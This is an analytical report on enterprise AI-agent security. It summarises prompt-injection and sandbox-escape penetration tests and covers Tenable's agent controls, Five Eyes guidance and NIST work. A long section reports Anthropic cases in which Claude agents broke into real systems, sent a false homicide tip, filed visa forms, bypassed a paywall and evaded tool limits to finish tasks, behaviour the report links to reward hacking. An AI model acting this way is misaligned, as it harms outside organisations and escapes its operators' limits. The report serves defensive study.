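### Reading the settings or attacking the agent

All of these scores rely on configuration, meaning an agent's recorded settings and permissions. Software can check every agent's configuration often and with little effort, but a setting is only weak evidence that a safeguard works. Attacking the agent can prove that a path is real, but this takes skilled people and covers only the attacks they try.

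Zenity does both kinds of work. At the Black Hat conference in August 2025, its researchers demonstrated an attack that hid instructions in a document. When ChatGPT processed the document, it searched the victim's connected Google Drive for API keys and sent them out in the address of an image, much as EchoLeak did. A configuration review would have found an approved application with an approved connection to Google Drive.

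In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two penetration tests that their team at IBM carried out on proprietary agent products in 2025. They wanted to know whether stricter development had made these products safer than open-source agents.

The first product was an assistant that diagnoses bugs in code on GitHub and can propose fixes. It starts when a repository's owner puts a special tag on an issue (a bug report or request). The testers wrote an issue with instructions inside a link with no visible text. The owner would see an ordinary bug report, but the assistant read the instructions too. It also tended to give more weight to a fabricated error message than to the code itself, so an attacker could influence the fix it proposed.

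The assistant could run commands from an approved list, and its developers had banned some dangerous options. For the file-search command *find*, they banned one option that runs other programs but missed another that does the same. The testers used gaps like this to take control of the container where the assistant ran. From there they could reach cloud storage holding copies of other repositories that used the assistant.

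The second product let users build and publish their own agents. The testers asked its model for code that would give them remote control of the machine. The model identified the code as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. A debugging screen also ran users' code without involving the model, so safety training could not have blocked code entered there. The container did not limit outgoing connections, and files from one session could remain in a later one.

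A good configuration review would probably have found the open network access and the leftover files. It might also have rated the GitHub assistant as fairly safe, because the assistant had a list of approved commands, ran on monitored infrastructure and started only when a person tagged an issue. None of these safeguards stopped the attack. The developers had treated the owner's tag as consent to "any and all actions performed by the agent", but the owner could not see the hidden text. The monitoring raised no alarm because the commands came from a trusted internal service.

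The testers had access to the assistant's source code, which sped up their work, but they think a determined attacker could have succeeded without it. The assistant was public and gave detailed replies even when an attack failed, so an attacker could have practised on a private repository first. Two products are too few to estimate how common such flaws are.

To judge whether agents had improved since then, the IBM team reviewed OpenClaw's code as it stood in February 2026 but did not retest the two products. They found several layers of defence in OpenClaw, but its main session still ran outside a sandbox by default.

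They also found that OpenClaw's permission rules apply at several levels (the whole system, the agent, the session and the tool), with complicated rules about which level takes precedence. An owner can write a valid rule that does not do what they intended, and an automated audit may pass it. This is a problem for any product that scores agents by their settings.

### Which test suits which layer

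Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Securing the AI Agent* that no single kind of test can cover an agent, because different flaws require different evidence to prove. Their team at the Chinese technology company Tencent built AI-Infra-Guard, an open-source tool that uses a different method for each of four layers.

| Layer | Example of a flaw | Test method | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | A model server open to the internet without a login | Fixed rules that recognise known software and versions | A known pattern in the server's reply |
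| Tools and protocols | An MCP tool with a poisoned description | A language model reads the code and descriptions | Reasoning about what the code or text does |
| Agent behaviour | An agent that reveals its private instructions | A language model attacks the agent over several messages | What the agent does in response |
| Model | A model that answers a harmful request in disguise | Many attack variations, with another model judging the replies | The success rate over many attempts |

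They recommend the method that uses the fewest resources and still produces the necessary evidence. A fixed rule can find an open server faster and more reliably than a language model, but it can't establish whether an agent will obey a hidden instruction. An inventory can show that an agent has an email tool, but finding out whether a stranger can make the agent send an email requires trying an attack.

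Findings within one layer can differ in strength. AI-Infra-Guard can request a settings file from a server and confirm that it contains a password, which is close to proof of an exposure. Matching a version number to a published flaw is weaker evidence. Of the tool's 1,443 vulnerability rules, 87 have no version condition and flag a program whenever they detect it. Yang and colleagues label these findings as inferred. A ranking that dropped those labels would mix guesses with confirmed exposures. The number of rules indicates how much the tool looks for, but the researchers warn that it does not measure effectiveness.

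Testing each layer separately can also miss how flaws combine. In IBM's GitHub test, hidden text misled the model, a gap in the command list let it run code, and a poorly isolated container exposed other repositories. Testers who reported each flaw separately might have rated all three moderate. Attack path analysis can help by connecting them, but only if someone has recorded all three in a form that software can compare.

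### AgentRiskBOM: recording what an agent may do

A software bill of materials lists the packages inside a program, so that a company can quickly tell whether it uses one with a newly discovered flaw. In *AgentRiskBOM*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) propose a similar record of what an agent has permission to do. In their example, a software bill of materials might show that an agent includes a browser library, but would not show whether the agent can email outsiders without approval.

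The record has ten groups of fields, covering the agent's owner and purpose, model, prompts, tools, memory and data, running environment, autonomy, links to other agents, audit logs, and the origin of the record. Tool entries include permissions and side effects, and the autonomy group covers approval steps and any emergency stop. Owners can mark a field as unknown, which is better than leaving it blank, because a reviewer might assume a blank field is safe.

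Dutta and Moharir filled in an AgentRiskBOM record for each of 13 open-source agents, including AutoGPT and OpenHands. They then compared the format with three others on 16 kinds of information. AgentRiskBOM scored 14, an ordinary software parts list scored 1, and two formats designed for AI models scored 1.5 and 2. However, the researchers chose the 16 kinds themselves, and 13 of them appear in none of the other formats. The comparison shows that AgentRiskBOM contains different information, but it cannot show whether companies using it have fewer incidents.

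In another test, the researchers made 33 changes to the records, such as adding a tool, removing an approval step or turning off logging, and their software identified all of them. The test was easy because the software only had to compare two structured files. This comparison could still be useful before a release, when a busy reviewer might not notice that an agent has gained permission to delete files. It would not have found the payroll connection in the invented example unless somebody had declared that connection.

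The researchers also give each agent a risk score out of 100, based on its autonomy, most dangerous tool, data sensitivity, external exposure, lasting memory and weak governance. AutoGPT scored highest, with 71. Seven of the 13 agents combined high autonomy with powerful tools, but only AutoGPT was labeled "High", so the label depends heavily on where the researchers set the threshold.

To check the score, Dutta and Moharir built a second formula with different weights. The two formulas put the agents in roughly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical order, but gave the same label to only six of the 13 agents (46%). Dutta and Moharir accept that human reviewers need to calibrate the labels, and recommend using the score to decide what to review first, not to certify an agent as safe.

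### Whether the scores predict incidents

Agreement between two formulas is weak evidence that either predicts attacks, because both may share mistaken assumptions. Dutta and Moharir used no incident data. In its descriptions of the scores, Tenable explains how it ranks assets but does not report how often high-scoring agents later had incidents. Buyers can therefore reasonably treat the scores as a structured opinion about where to look first.

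Better evidence is available for ordinary software flaws. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days, and its maintainers check the estimates against recorded attacks. Tenable displays these estimates beside its own ratings. Producing and checking such estimates for agents would require records of many incidents, including how each agent was configured beforehand.

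One company would struggle to run such a test alone. Suppose it has 1,000 agents, ranks 200 of them as high risk, and has ten incidents in a year. If the score were useless, about two incidents would fall in the high-risk group. Four would be weak evidence that the score works, since four or more would fall there by chance about 12% of the time. Six or more would be convincing, since that would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, but few companies are likely to have ten known incidents.

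Acting on the scores makes them harder to test. If the security team fixes the highest-ranked agents first and the fixes work, those agents will have fewer incidents, and the scores will appear wrong. A fairer test would be to calculate scores from records made before anyone acted on the scores, then compare them with the incidents that followed.

Until somebody does this, the parts of a score are probably more useful than the total, because a team can verify that an agent is open to the internet and can read customer records but can't verify that its risk is 700.

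### When the security product runs agents

Tenable also sells its own agent, Hexa AI, which became generally available on 19 May 2026. It can search a customer's security data, launch scans, tag assets and create repair tickets. Tenable says that access is on by default and that the version inside the product uses Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon Bedrock.

Hexa AI reads text that attackers can influence. In a post on how it controls the agent, Tenable says that outsiders partly write the hostnames, certificate fields and service banners in a security platform. An attacker could therefore hide an instruction in a computer's name. Filtering out email from strangers would not help, because the scanner collects this text in its normal work. AI-Infra-Guard has the same problem when its language model reads suspicious code, and Yang and colleagues designed it to treat everything it examines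 as untrusted.

Tenable says it treats its agents as untrusted insiders. Software outside the model checks every tool call against the permissions of the person who made the request. Filters examine text before the model reads it and check the model's replies. Before changing anything, the agent has to propose the exact change and state how many devices it affects, and a person has to approve it. These are sensible choices, especially the permission check, which still works if the model has been fooled.

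Tenable's post also describes problems found during development. The model incorrectly reported tags as missing. It could also respond to a vague request, such as "clean up my criticals", by planning bulk changes to assets that the user had no right to see. Tenable now runs more than 100 test conversations against every change to the product, and any unexpected destructive action fails the run. These are Tenable's own tests, and the post does not include their scores.

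Tenable's marketing describes more autonomy than these controls seem to allow. In July, Tenable (2026) announced routines that would run overnight and at weekends "without human intervention", including one that finds critical exposures, triggers repairs and checks that they worked. But according to the May release notes, a person must confirm any change, and the Agent Center, a page Tenable added on 4 August for supervising routines, highlights those that have paused for a person's input. A routine can probably analyse data alone at night but would have to wait until morning to change anything. Customers who want repairs at weekends should check whether routines can make them unattended.

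Approval also becomes a weaker check as the number of requests grows, because a person facing 40 proposals may approve them without reading the device lists.

A second version of Hexa AI lets customers connect their own AI software to Tenable's data through an MCP server. Tenable says this server offers 90 tools and gives the connected agent the same permissions as the person whose API keys it uses. With read access, the agent can search for vulnerabilities and the computers that have them. With the highest level of access, it can also delete scans and policies, which would leave the security team with less data about its systems. In Tenable's examples, the user confirms each change, but the customer supplies the model and the software around it, so this safeguard probably depends partly on how they are set up.

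The data also goes to the model provider the customer chooses. Tenable instructs Claude Desktop users to put both API keys in a settings file on their computer. A malicious skill or MCP server on that computer could read the file and use the keys to download a list of the customer's unfixed flaws, ranked by how useful they would be to an attacker.

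## Anthropic's agents on live websites: known agents acting outside their task

Tenable treats its own agents as untrusted insiders largely because an outsider might deceive them. But an agent can also overstep its task without being deceived. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude models that submitted forms, ran commands and collected data on other organisations' websites without being asked. Anthropic had deployed these agents itself, so they were not shadow agents. Nobody had stolen their credentials, as happened in the Drift intrusion, and no hidden instructions were involved.

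### What Anthropic reviewed

Most of the cases came from a review of transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model read, wrote and did. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the review began in July with cybersecurity evaluations, which were supposed to run without internet access. Anthropic then added runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, including tests that deliberately allowed access. Anthropic looked for serious break-ins first, then for milder misconduct.

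Anthropic searched for serious break-ins by its agents and found four. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems. The scan missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August, while gathering records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident, from January.

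It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. A person spending one minute on each would have needed about 77 working years. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

### Four kinds of action

The October report covers the milder cases. Park's (2026) detailed Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들*, lists where Anthropic observed each kind of case.

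| What the agent did | Example | Where it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Used a software flaw to run commands on someone else's server | Ran a calculation on a university's server during a scientific analysis | Web-search and science evaluations, internal evaluations |
| Submitted a sensitive form on a real website | Sent an invented tip to a police site | Computer-use evaluations, internal use |
| Reached data that required a token or a fee | Took map data from a local government site | A question-answering evaluation, internal use |
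| Got around limits on its tool for fetching web pages | Used an outside web service to avoid a length limit | Several models, first noticed inside Anthropic |

In each example the agent was trying to finish its assignment. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" (quoted in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). One likely cause is reward hacking. Models learn many skills by trial and error, and if a training exercise accidentally rewards a workaround, the model may try similar ones elsewhere.

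In one case, a model submitted forms on an unnamed government website when it should have stopped before the last step. According to *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026), these were 20 incomplete visa applications that reached the US State Department in May and August, after practice versions of the site failed to load.

### How often it happened

Anthropic does not give an incident rate. Rijo points out that the report omits the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed and the share of runs affected, and that nobody outside the company has verified the cases. Dividing four serious incidents by 481 million transcripts would give a misleadingly low rate, because most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the models in them had little chance to affect anyone.

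The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%). With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval is wide, at about 11% to 35%. The testers had also told the model to hack something, so the rate is a poor estimate for an agent that books travel.

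Even a very low rate of overstepping could matter to a company that uses agents heavily. Suppose an agent oversteps once in every 1,000 tasks. A company that tries it on 100 tasks before approving it has only about a 10% chance of seeing it overstep (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). If staff then give the agent 5,000 tasks a week, they can expect it to overstep about five times. Anthropic runs each evaluation task hundreds or thousands of times, which is one reason it finds behaviour that a customer's trial would miss.

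### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved killings. The model filled in and submitted the page's form as if it were a person who might have information about one of the murders.

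The police learned of this on 7 October, when Anthropic notified them, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the submission. They searched the site's records and found that it had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The site's filter, not any control at Anthropic, stopped the tip, and no detective appears to have spent time on it.

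The police department complained that it had heard nothing for months, according to Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026). It called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026). In a statement that Fortune quotes, the department said that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families, and that technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

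The January break-in went unnoticed for longer, about seven months. Anthropic had a transcript of each incident all along, but nobody had examined it for this kind of conduct.

### Tests and ordinary work

Most of the serious incidents happened under conditions a business customer would not normally create. In the four break-ins, Anthropic's testing partner had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but had misconfigured the environment. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. The models also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards in Anthropic's released products. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports that one model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python code, and that another attacked a real company's website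 in four runs.

| Incident | What the agent was supposed to do | Conditions | Who else was affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's four break-ins | Attack a simulated target | Internet on by mistake, safeguards off | Owners of real systems |
| UK test of Mythos 5 | Attack a simulated network | Internet on deliberately, safeguards off | Real people and organisations |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Complete internal training and evaluation tasks | Some safeguards off | Hugging Face |
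| WorkOS, October 2026 | Work inside a security researcher's test environment | The agent escaped | WorkOS |
| Philadelphia tip, July 2026 | Carry out example tasks on web pages | Live internet | Philadelphia police |
| Georgia vote counts, disclosed October 2026 | Collect public data for a statistics project | Ordinary internal use | A Georgia state agency |

Hugging Face and WorkOS had no part in the tests that went wrong but had to deal with the intrusions. OpenAI's agents have caused other incidents of this kind. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, describes groups of these agents working together to break into websites, including some run by the Australian government, in search of information.

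The Georgia case is the closest to everyday office work. Claude bypassed a fee on a state website to retrieve total vote counts while someone at Anthropic was using it to gather public statistics. *Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall, Anthropic Confirms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that Claude did this "without being asked to". Claude did not open the voter registration system, read any individual's record or change any votes. A market researcher who asks an agent for competitors' prices could easily create a similar situation, and their employer might then have to explain why it had not paid for the data.

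The evaluations in the October report are also closer to business use than the hacking tests. They involved searching the web, analysing data and filling in forms, tasks that companies already give to agents.

### What an inventory, a permission review and monitoring would have caught

An agent inventory would not have caught any of Anthropic's cases. Anthropic already knew which models it was running and who was responsible for them, and the affected organisations could not have listed in advance agents that belonged to someone else. An inventory of its own internet-facing software could have helped WorkOS, because the agent got in through an internal tool that the company had left open.

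A permission review would have helped in some cases. A reviewer could have noticed that Haiku 4.5 could submit forms on any website, and limited it to practice sites or required a person to approve each submission. In the four break-ins, a review based on documents would have wrongly recorded that the models had no internet access, and someone would have had to test the connection to find the error.

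The Georgia case is harder because Claude gained access to the paid data during the task, so a list of its permissions made beforehand would not have included that access. The university's server is a similar problem because the weakness was in the university's software, and no setting at Anthropic granted the right to use it. A reviewer could have blocked both only by restricting which sites the agent could contact, but an agent that searches for obscure facts needs to visit sites that nobody has listed in advance.

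Activity monitoring could have caught all of these actions, since each left a record, but only if it compared them with the agent's task. Submitting a form on a public website is normal for a browser agent, and the tip was wrong only because nobody had any information about a murder. A runtime check like those Microsoft and CrowdStrike sell would probably have let the tip through if it was designed to recognise stolen passwords or malicious commands.

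Monitoring also has to be fast. With a weekly review, Anthropic could have warned the police within days, but only a check before submission would have kept the tip off the site. The survey of audit practices in the first section suggests that many companies can't do either type of check.

People outside Anthropic sometimes notice this behavior independently, and perhaps first. The operator of da.gd, a free web service that Claude models had used to get around their limits, contacted Anthropic about the traffic.

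### What Anthropic changed

By the end of August, Anthropic had deployed a classifier that checks for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the classifier blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This should help with incidents like the four break-ins. It is less suited to the Philadelphia case, where the model was supposed to be online.

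In October the company went further and switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that newer monitoring tools work reliably. Rijo reports that, according to Anthropic, these tools blocked every case in the report. The tools needed to pass this test, but it was an easy one because the developers already knew what the cases looked like. Anthropic is also changing its training to make the behaviour less likely, and has added measures to block actions like the one in Georgia.

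Turning off internet access makes models harder to compare, because developers usually run web-search tests on the live web and need the same conditions for each model. It also protects outsiders only during evaluations. The Georgia case happened during internal use, and customers' agents often need the web for their tasks.

Anthropic thinks it might have avoided some failures by stating in each task which systems the agent could use, what it was allowed to do and where the network boundary lay. Customers can do this too. But according to Park, Anthropic accepts that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day, so it does not rely on better instructions alone.

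### The case that the harm was small and newer models are better

Anthropic says the October cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the break-ins. The known details support this. The tip went to a spam folder, the vote counts were public totals, and as far as Anthropic knows no customer data was involved. But Anthropic is estimating the harm from its own agents, and it withheld most of the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It briefed the White House and notified each government agency.

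Anthropic argues that the misconduct was narrow even in the break-ins. The models kept trying to solve the exercise they were given, sometimes tried to stop, and never hid what they had done or coordinated with other agents. The company concluded in September that such behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The October report weakens that argument somewhat, because a model with a scientific task also exploited a flaw in someone else's server, though with far milder consequences.

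Anthropic tested whether the break-ins were honest mistakes by models that believed they were in a simulation. It edited a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, and Mythos 5 still attacked, even though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm.

Newer Claude models attacked less often when the UK AI Security Institute replayed its scenario, according to its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), but they also said more often that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may come from models recognising the test, and might not carry over to a customer's real systems. Сизов reports that Anthropic says its alignment training is not yet sufficient for skills such as web search and computer use, which are the skills office agents use most.

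## The Five Eyes guidance compared with what products offer

On 1 May 2026, six government cybersecurity agencies from the countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance published joint advice on adopting AI agents. Two are American, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), and the others are from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes the 30-page document as the alliance's first cybersecurity guidance specifically on agents.

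The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* covers both attackers who deceive agents and agents that overstep on their own, as Anthropic's did. It sorts the risks into five categories.

| Category | What can go wrong | An example from the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker uses its identity | A calendar bot can read everyone's meetings, not only those of the person asking |
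| Design and configuration | Unsafe choices at set-up leave an opening | A support agent keeps relying on permission checks from when it started |
| Behaviour | An agent does something its owner did not intend | An agent with the job of keeping a system running turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structure | Connections between agents and tools spread a fault | One agent invents an answer and other agents accept it as true |
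| Accountability | Nobody can establish what caused a result | Several agents handle a payment that turns out wrong, and the records are in fragments |

The agencies' risk categories overlap. In one scenario, an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs. The agencies present this as a behaviour risk, but it happens because the agent can write to almost any file and follows instructions from someone outside the IT team.

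### The procurement agent

The agencies illustrate privilege risk with a procurement agent that approves purchases and writes to suppliers. To reduce friction, the organisation gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contract files, and reviews these permissions only at deployment. Over time, other agents come to rely on its output and trust its actions.

An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's excessive permissions. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action, so the organisation is slow to notice. The agencies call this a confused deputy.

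The right defence depends on how control of a minor tool gives the attacker the agent's powers, which the scenario does not specify. If the tool has access to the agent's token, the attacker could copy the token and use it directly, as the Drift intruders did. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two identity specialists at the US standards agency, recommends methods that tie a token to a secret key, so that a stolen copy is useless without the key. But if the attacker hides instructions in the tool's replies, the agent makes the requests itself, with a valid token and the right key. The organisation then needs to limit what the agent can do or check the action.

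Checking permissions at every request would help, but how much depends on how narrow the permissions are. If the agent can approve invoices of up to $10,000, an attacker who wants $90,000 could submit ten invoices for $9,000, and each would pass the check. A daily limit of $20,000 would block the third invoice and keep that day's loss to $18,000, even if nobody had recognised the fraud.

### What the agencies recommend

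The agencies want organisations to use their agent inventory to control access. An organisation should keep a trusted registry, tie each agent's identity to an authorised role, and regularly compare the registry with the agents that are running. It should deny access to any agent or key not in the registry. Each agent should have its own keys or certificates.

Permissions should cover only the current task. For high-impact actions, agents should get credentials when they need them and prove their identity again before each privileged request. A central policy service should approve or deny each request as it arrives, which would prevent the support agent in the table from relying on old approvals.

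The agencies say monitoring should cover an agent's tool calls, memory and reasoning as well as its inputs and outputs. They also suggest comparing the agent's stated intentions with its behaviour, and using several independent monitoring systems to check each other.

The Five Eyes agencies advise that people, never the agent, decide in advance which actions need human approval, such as system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records. They also advise classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and keeping earlier versions of an agent so that staff can return to one that worked. Restoring an earlier version does not reverse a payment or unsend an email, so actions with effects outside the organisation need approval more than edits to an internal draft do.

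NIST is more wary of human approval and warns in its post of consent fatigue, in which people click "allow" without thinking so they can keep working. Attackers already exploit the same habit by sending login prompts until someone accepts one. A browsing agent that needed approval for every outgoing connection could produce hundreds of requests a day. One alternative in the post is to have a person approve a "flight plan" of actions in advance.

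The most restrictive advice is in the introduction, where the agencies write that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They also suggest considering whether to drop a repetitive, low-value process instead of giving it to an agent.

### How far the products go

Vendors sell five types of control relevant to these risks. Discovery finds agents, and identity systems give them accounts and permissions. Posture scoring ranks agents by their settings and connections, runtime blocking checks actions before they happen, and logging records those actions. The table gives a rough judgement of how well these controls address each risk, leaving out controls that do little for it.

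| Risk | Answers most of it | Answers part of it | Nothing mature exists for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege | Identity, because an administrator can give each agent narrow permissions | Discovery finds agents to review, posture scoring finds excess access, and runtime blocking stops some misuse | Spotting a permitted request that serves the wrong person |
| Design and configuration | Posture scoring, because software can compare most settings with rules | Identity systems can repeat permission checks, but only for services that rely on them | Telling whether several valid rules combine as the owner intended |
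| Behaviour | None | Runtime blocking stops recognisable attacks, identity limits the damage, and logging helps afterwards | Spotting an ordinary-looking action that is outside the task |
| Structure | None | Posture scoring maps the connections it knows about, and identity limits each agent's access | Stopping errors that spread between agents |
| Accountability | None | Logging records actions, identity separates agents from staff, and discovery can help find an owner | Tracing one decision through several agents or suppliers |

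Identity controls come closest to covering a whole category in the guidance, but many agents do not use them yet. NIST finds that people commonly share their own passwords with agents or run agents on a laptop under their own account, which gives the agents all of the user's access. Companies that sell identity software promise more. SC Media's *AI agents make identity the front line of enterprise security* (2026) reports that the industry's "next phase" will replace standing permissions with access granted when needed and give each agent a human owner.

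Posture scoring works well for settings that a product can read and interpret, but less well for OpenClaw's layered permission rules. IBM's testers found that a valid rule in OpenClaw might not do what its owner meant.

Discovery does not address any of the five risks by itself, but the other controls depend on it. The registries on sale differ from the one the agencies describe. Microsoft's adds many agents automatically, and CrowdStrike's Guardian can register an agent that nobody has approved. If an organisation gave access to every agent in such a registry, discovering a shadow agent would amount to approving it. The organisation needs a separate record of approval for each agent, and its databases and mail servers have to block any agent without one.

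Behaviour is harder because products mostly look for actions that are suspicious in themselves, which the false tip to the Philadelphia police was not.

### When one agent's fault reaches others

The agencies' scenario for structural risk begins with a small flaw rather than an attacker. The flaw makes a group of agents keep replanning and handing vague tasks to each other until the system runs short of resources. Some agents fail, and others fill the gaps with invented output, which the next agents accept. One of those agents then picks a malicious or badly configured tool, which returns harmful instructions that compromise another agent and expose sensitive data.

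Each product might detect only part of this. A posture score could show which agents are connected, but not that one had started inventing answers. Runtime blocking might catch the malicious tool but would probably miss the false statements that came before it.

The agencies recommend that agents authenticate each other with certificates. This would stop an outsider from posing as an agent, but it would not stop a compromised agent, or an uncompromised one that passes on a mistake, because both have valid certificates. The agencies also recommend separating agents with different functions and setting an expiry time when one agent delegates work to another.

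For moderately risky actions, the Five Eyes agencies suggest requiring several agents to agree. If a hidden instruction has a 20% chance of fooling each of three agents independently, the chance of fooling all three is only 0.8% (0.2³). But agents built on the same model are likely to make the same mistakes. If an instruction that fools one agent fools them all, the chance stays at 20%, and the extra agents add cost without adding safety. Using different models, or replacing one agent with a fixed rule, would make the check more independent. The agencies warn that a compromised agent can exploit consensus, and they also want a person to approve high-stakes actions.

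Standards for delegation between agents are also unfinished. If a travel agent asks a booking agent for a flight, and the booking agent asks a payment agent to pay, the payment agent should receive only the authority to buy that ticket. NIST describes a specification called Transaction Tokens that is meant to pass such limits along the chain and narrow them at each step, but it is still in development. WorkOS tells developers that NIST treats long chains of agents as an open question, so companies that depend on them should "expect to pioneer".

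### Responsibility across suppliers

The agencies tell organisations to define legal accountability for their agents in their policies and to assign responsibility for errors. A company's policy can do this for its own staff but does not bind its suppliers. After the Drift thefts, who had to warn customers and who paid would have depended on the customers' contracts with Salesloft, not on their security products.

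The guidance divides its advice among developers, vendors and operators, which helps a buyer work out what to ask of each. A buyer could ask a vendor how long its agent's tokens last and where they are stored. For outside components, the agencies recommend a registry of trusted components, a list of approved tools and versions, and a software bill of materials. These measures would help a company find out whether it uses a component with a known flaw, but not whether a token has been stolen from a supplier that uses only approved components.

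### Logs that look legitimate

The procurement agent's logs would accurately record that it approved the payments, but not who induced it to. An investigator would need to see that the agent had read a reply from the compromised tool just before the first payment.

The agencies recommend recording which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved. A reviewer could then search that record for every action that followed a reply from a given tool. The agencies also advise denying agents write access to their logs, and holding any request to delete a log until a person has reviewed the request. Either measure would have stopped the insider who wanted the firewall logs deleted.

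Detailed logs have drawbacks. The agencies acknowledge that agents produce very large logs, often repetitive and loosely structured, which makes it hard to extract anything useful. The logs could also contain customer data and passwords that the agent read, so an organisation has to protect them as carefully as the original files. Because an agent can behave differently when given the same prompt again, an investigator may not be able to confirm a theory by repeating the request.

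### What force the guidance has

The guidance is voluntary, and its disclaimer says that it is not legal advice and that the agencies accept no liability for losses from relying on it. It could still matter after a breach, when a customer or a court asks whether a company took reasonable care. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) tells the law firm's clients to anticipate rising compliance expectations and to keep "defensible records of risk mitigation". Forrester's *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS* expects adoption beyond the guidance's main audience of government bodies and critical infrastructure.

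### NIST's unfinished standards

Companies will have to get much of the detail they need from standards, and NIST's are at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a project on how to identify agents and control their access. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to a conference session description, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Identiverse), which calls the demonstration project "planned". The project's page at NIST's cybersecurity centre, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NCCoE), offers a summary of the comments and lists a draft project description as a later step.

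"SI" stands for "super intelligence", which US federal agencies must now write instead of "artificial intelligence" under an executive order of 29 September. The new name does not mean the documents cover only more advanced systems.

NIST is also adapting its main catalogue of security controls to AI. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* proposes one set of controls for single agents and another for groups of agents. NIST began consulting on the project in August 2025, but by 20 October 2026 the only outline it had posted was for predictive AI, not agents.

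Work on credentials is further along. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens, which apply directly to thefts like the one involving Drift. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series that began with the August post on identity. But the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, told NIST that the identity infrastructure agents rely on "is still maturing in its use and deployment".

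The most detailed recent US advice on agents that overstep their limits is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It defines a control incident as significant action that breaks the operator's limits and that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed. The false tip in Philadelphia might qualify if an organisation judged it serious enough, but EchoLeak would not, because an attacker's email gave the instruction. A company that counted only control incidents would therefore miss most attacks on agents.

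Several of the practices correspond to failures in Anthropic's cases. The agencies advise giving agents a clear task scope, restricting network access to approved destinations where possible, and testing the controls before relying on them. They also want organisations to coordinate with the people affected by an incident, notify the government, and set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents.

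### Legal duties to keep an inventory

Some binding rules and official guidance touch on agents without requiring a list of them. On 17 April 2026, US bank regulators updated their guidance on the risks of relying on models. Roval AI, a vendor that sells to banks, quotes a footnote in the guidance that leaves agents out of scope because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks have to work out suitable controls themselves. The regulators had promised a public request for information on agents, but Diagrid's *The 2026 Compliance Checklist for AI Agents in Banking* reported no sign of it by late August. Roval AI expects binding guidance on agents to take one to three years.

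Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to Diagrid, it requires a company to tell customers when they are dealing with an AI agent, unless this is obvious. To comply, the company must know which of its agents talk to customers, so in practice it needs at least a partial inventory. That inventory could leave out a coding agent with access to its production systems, even though that agent may be more dangerous than the ones that talk to customers.

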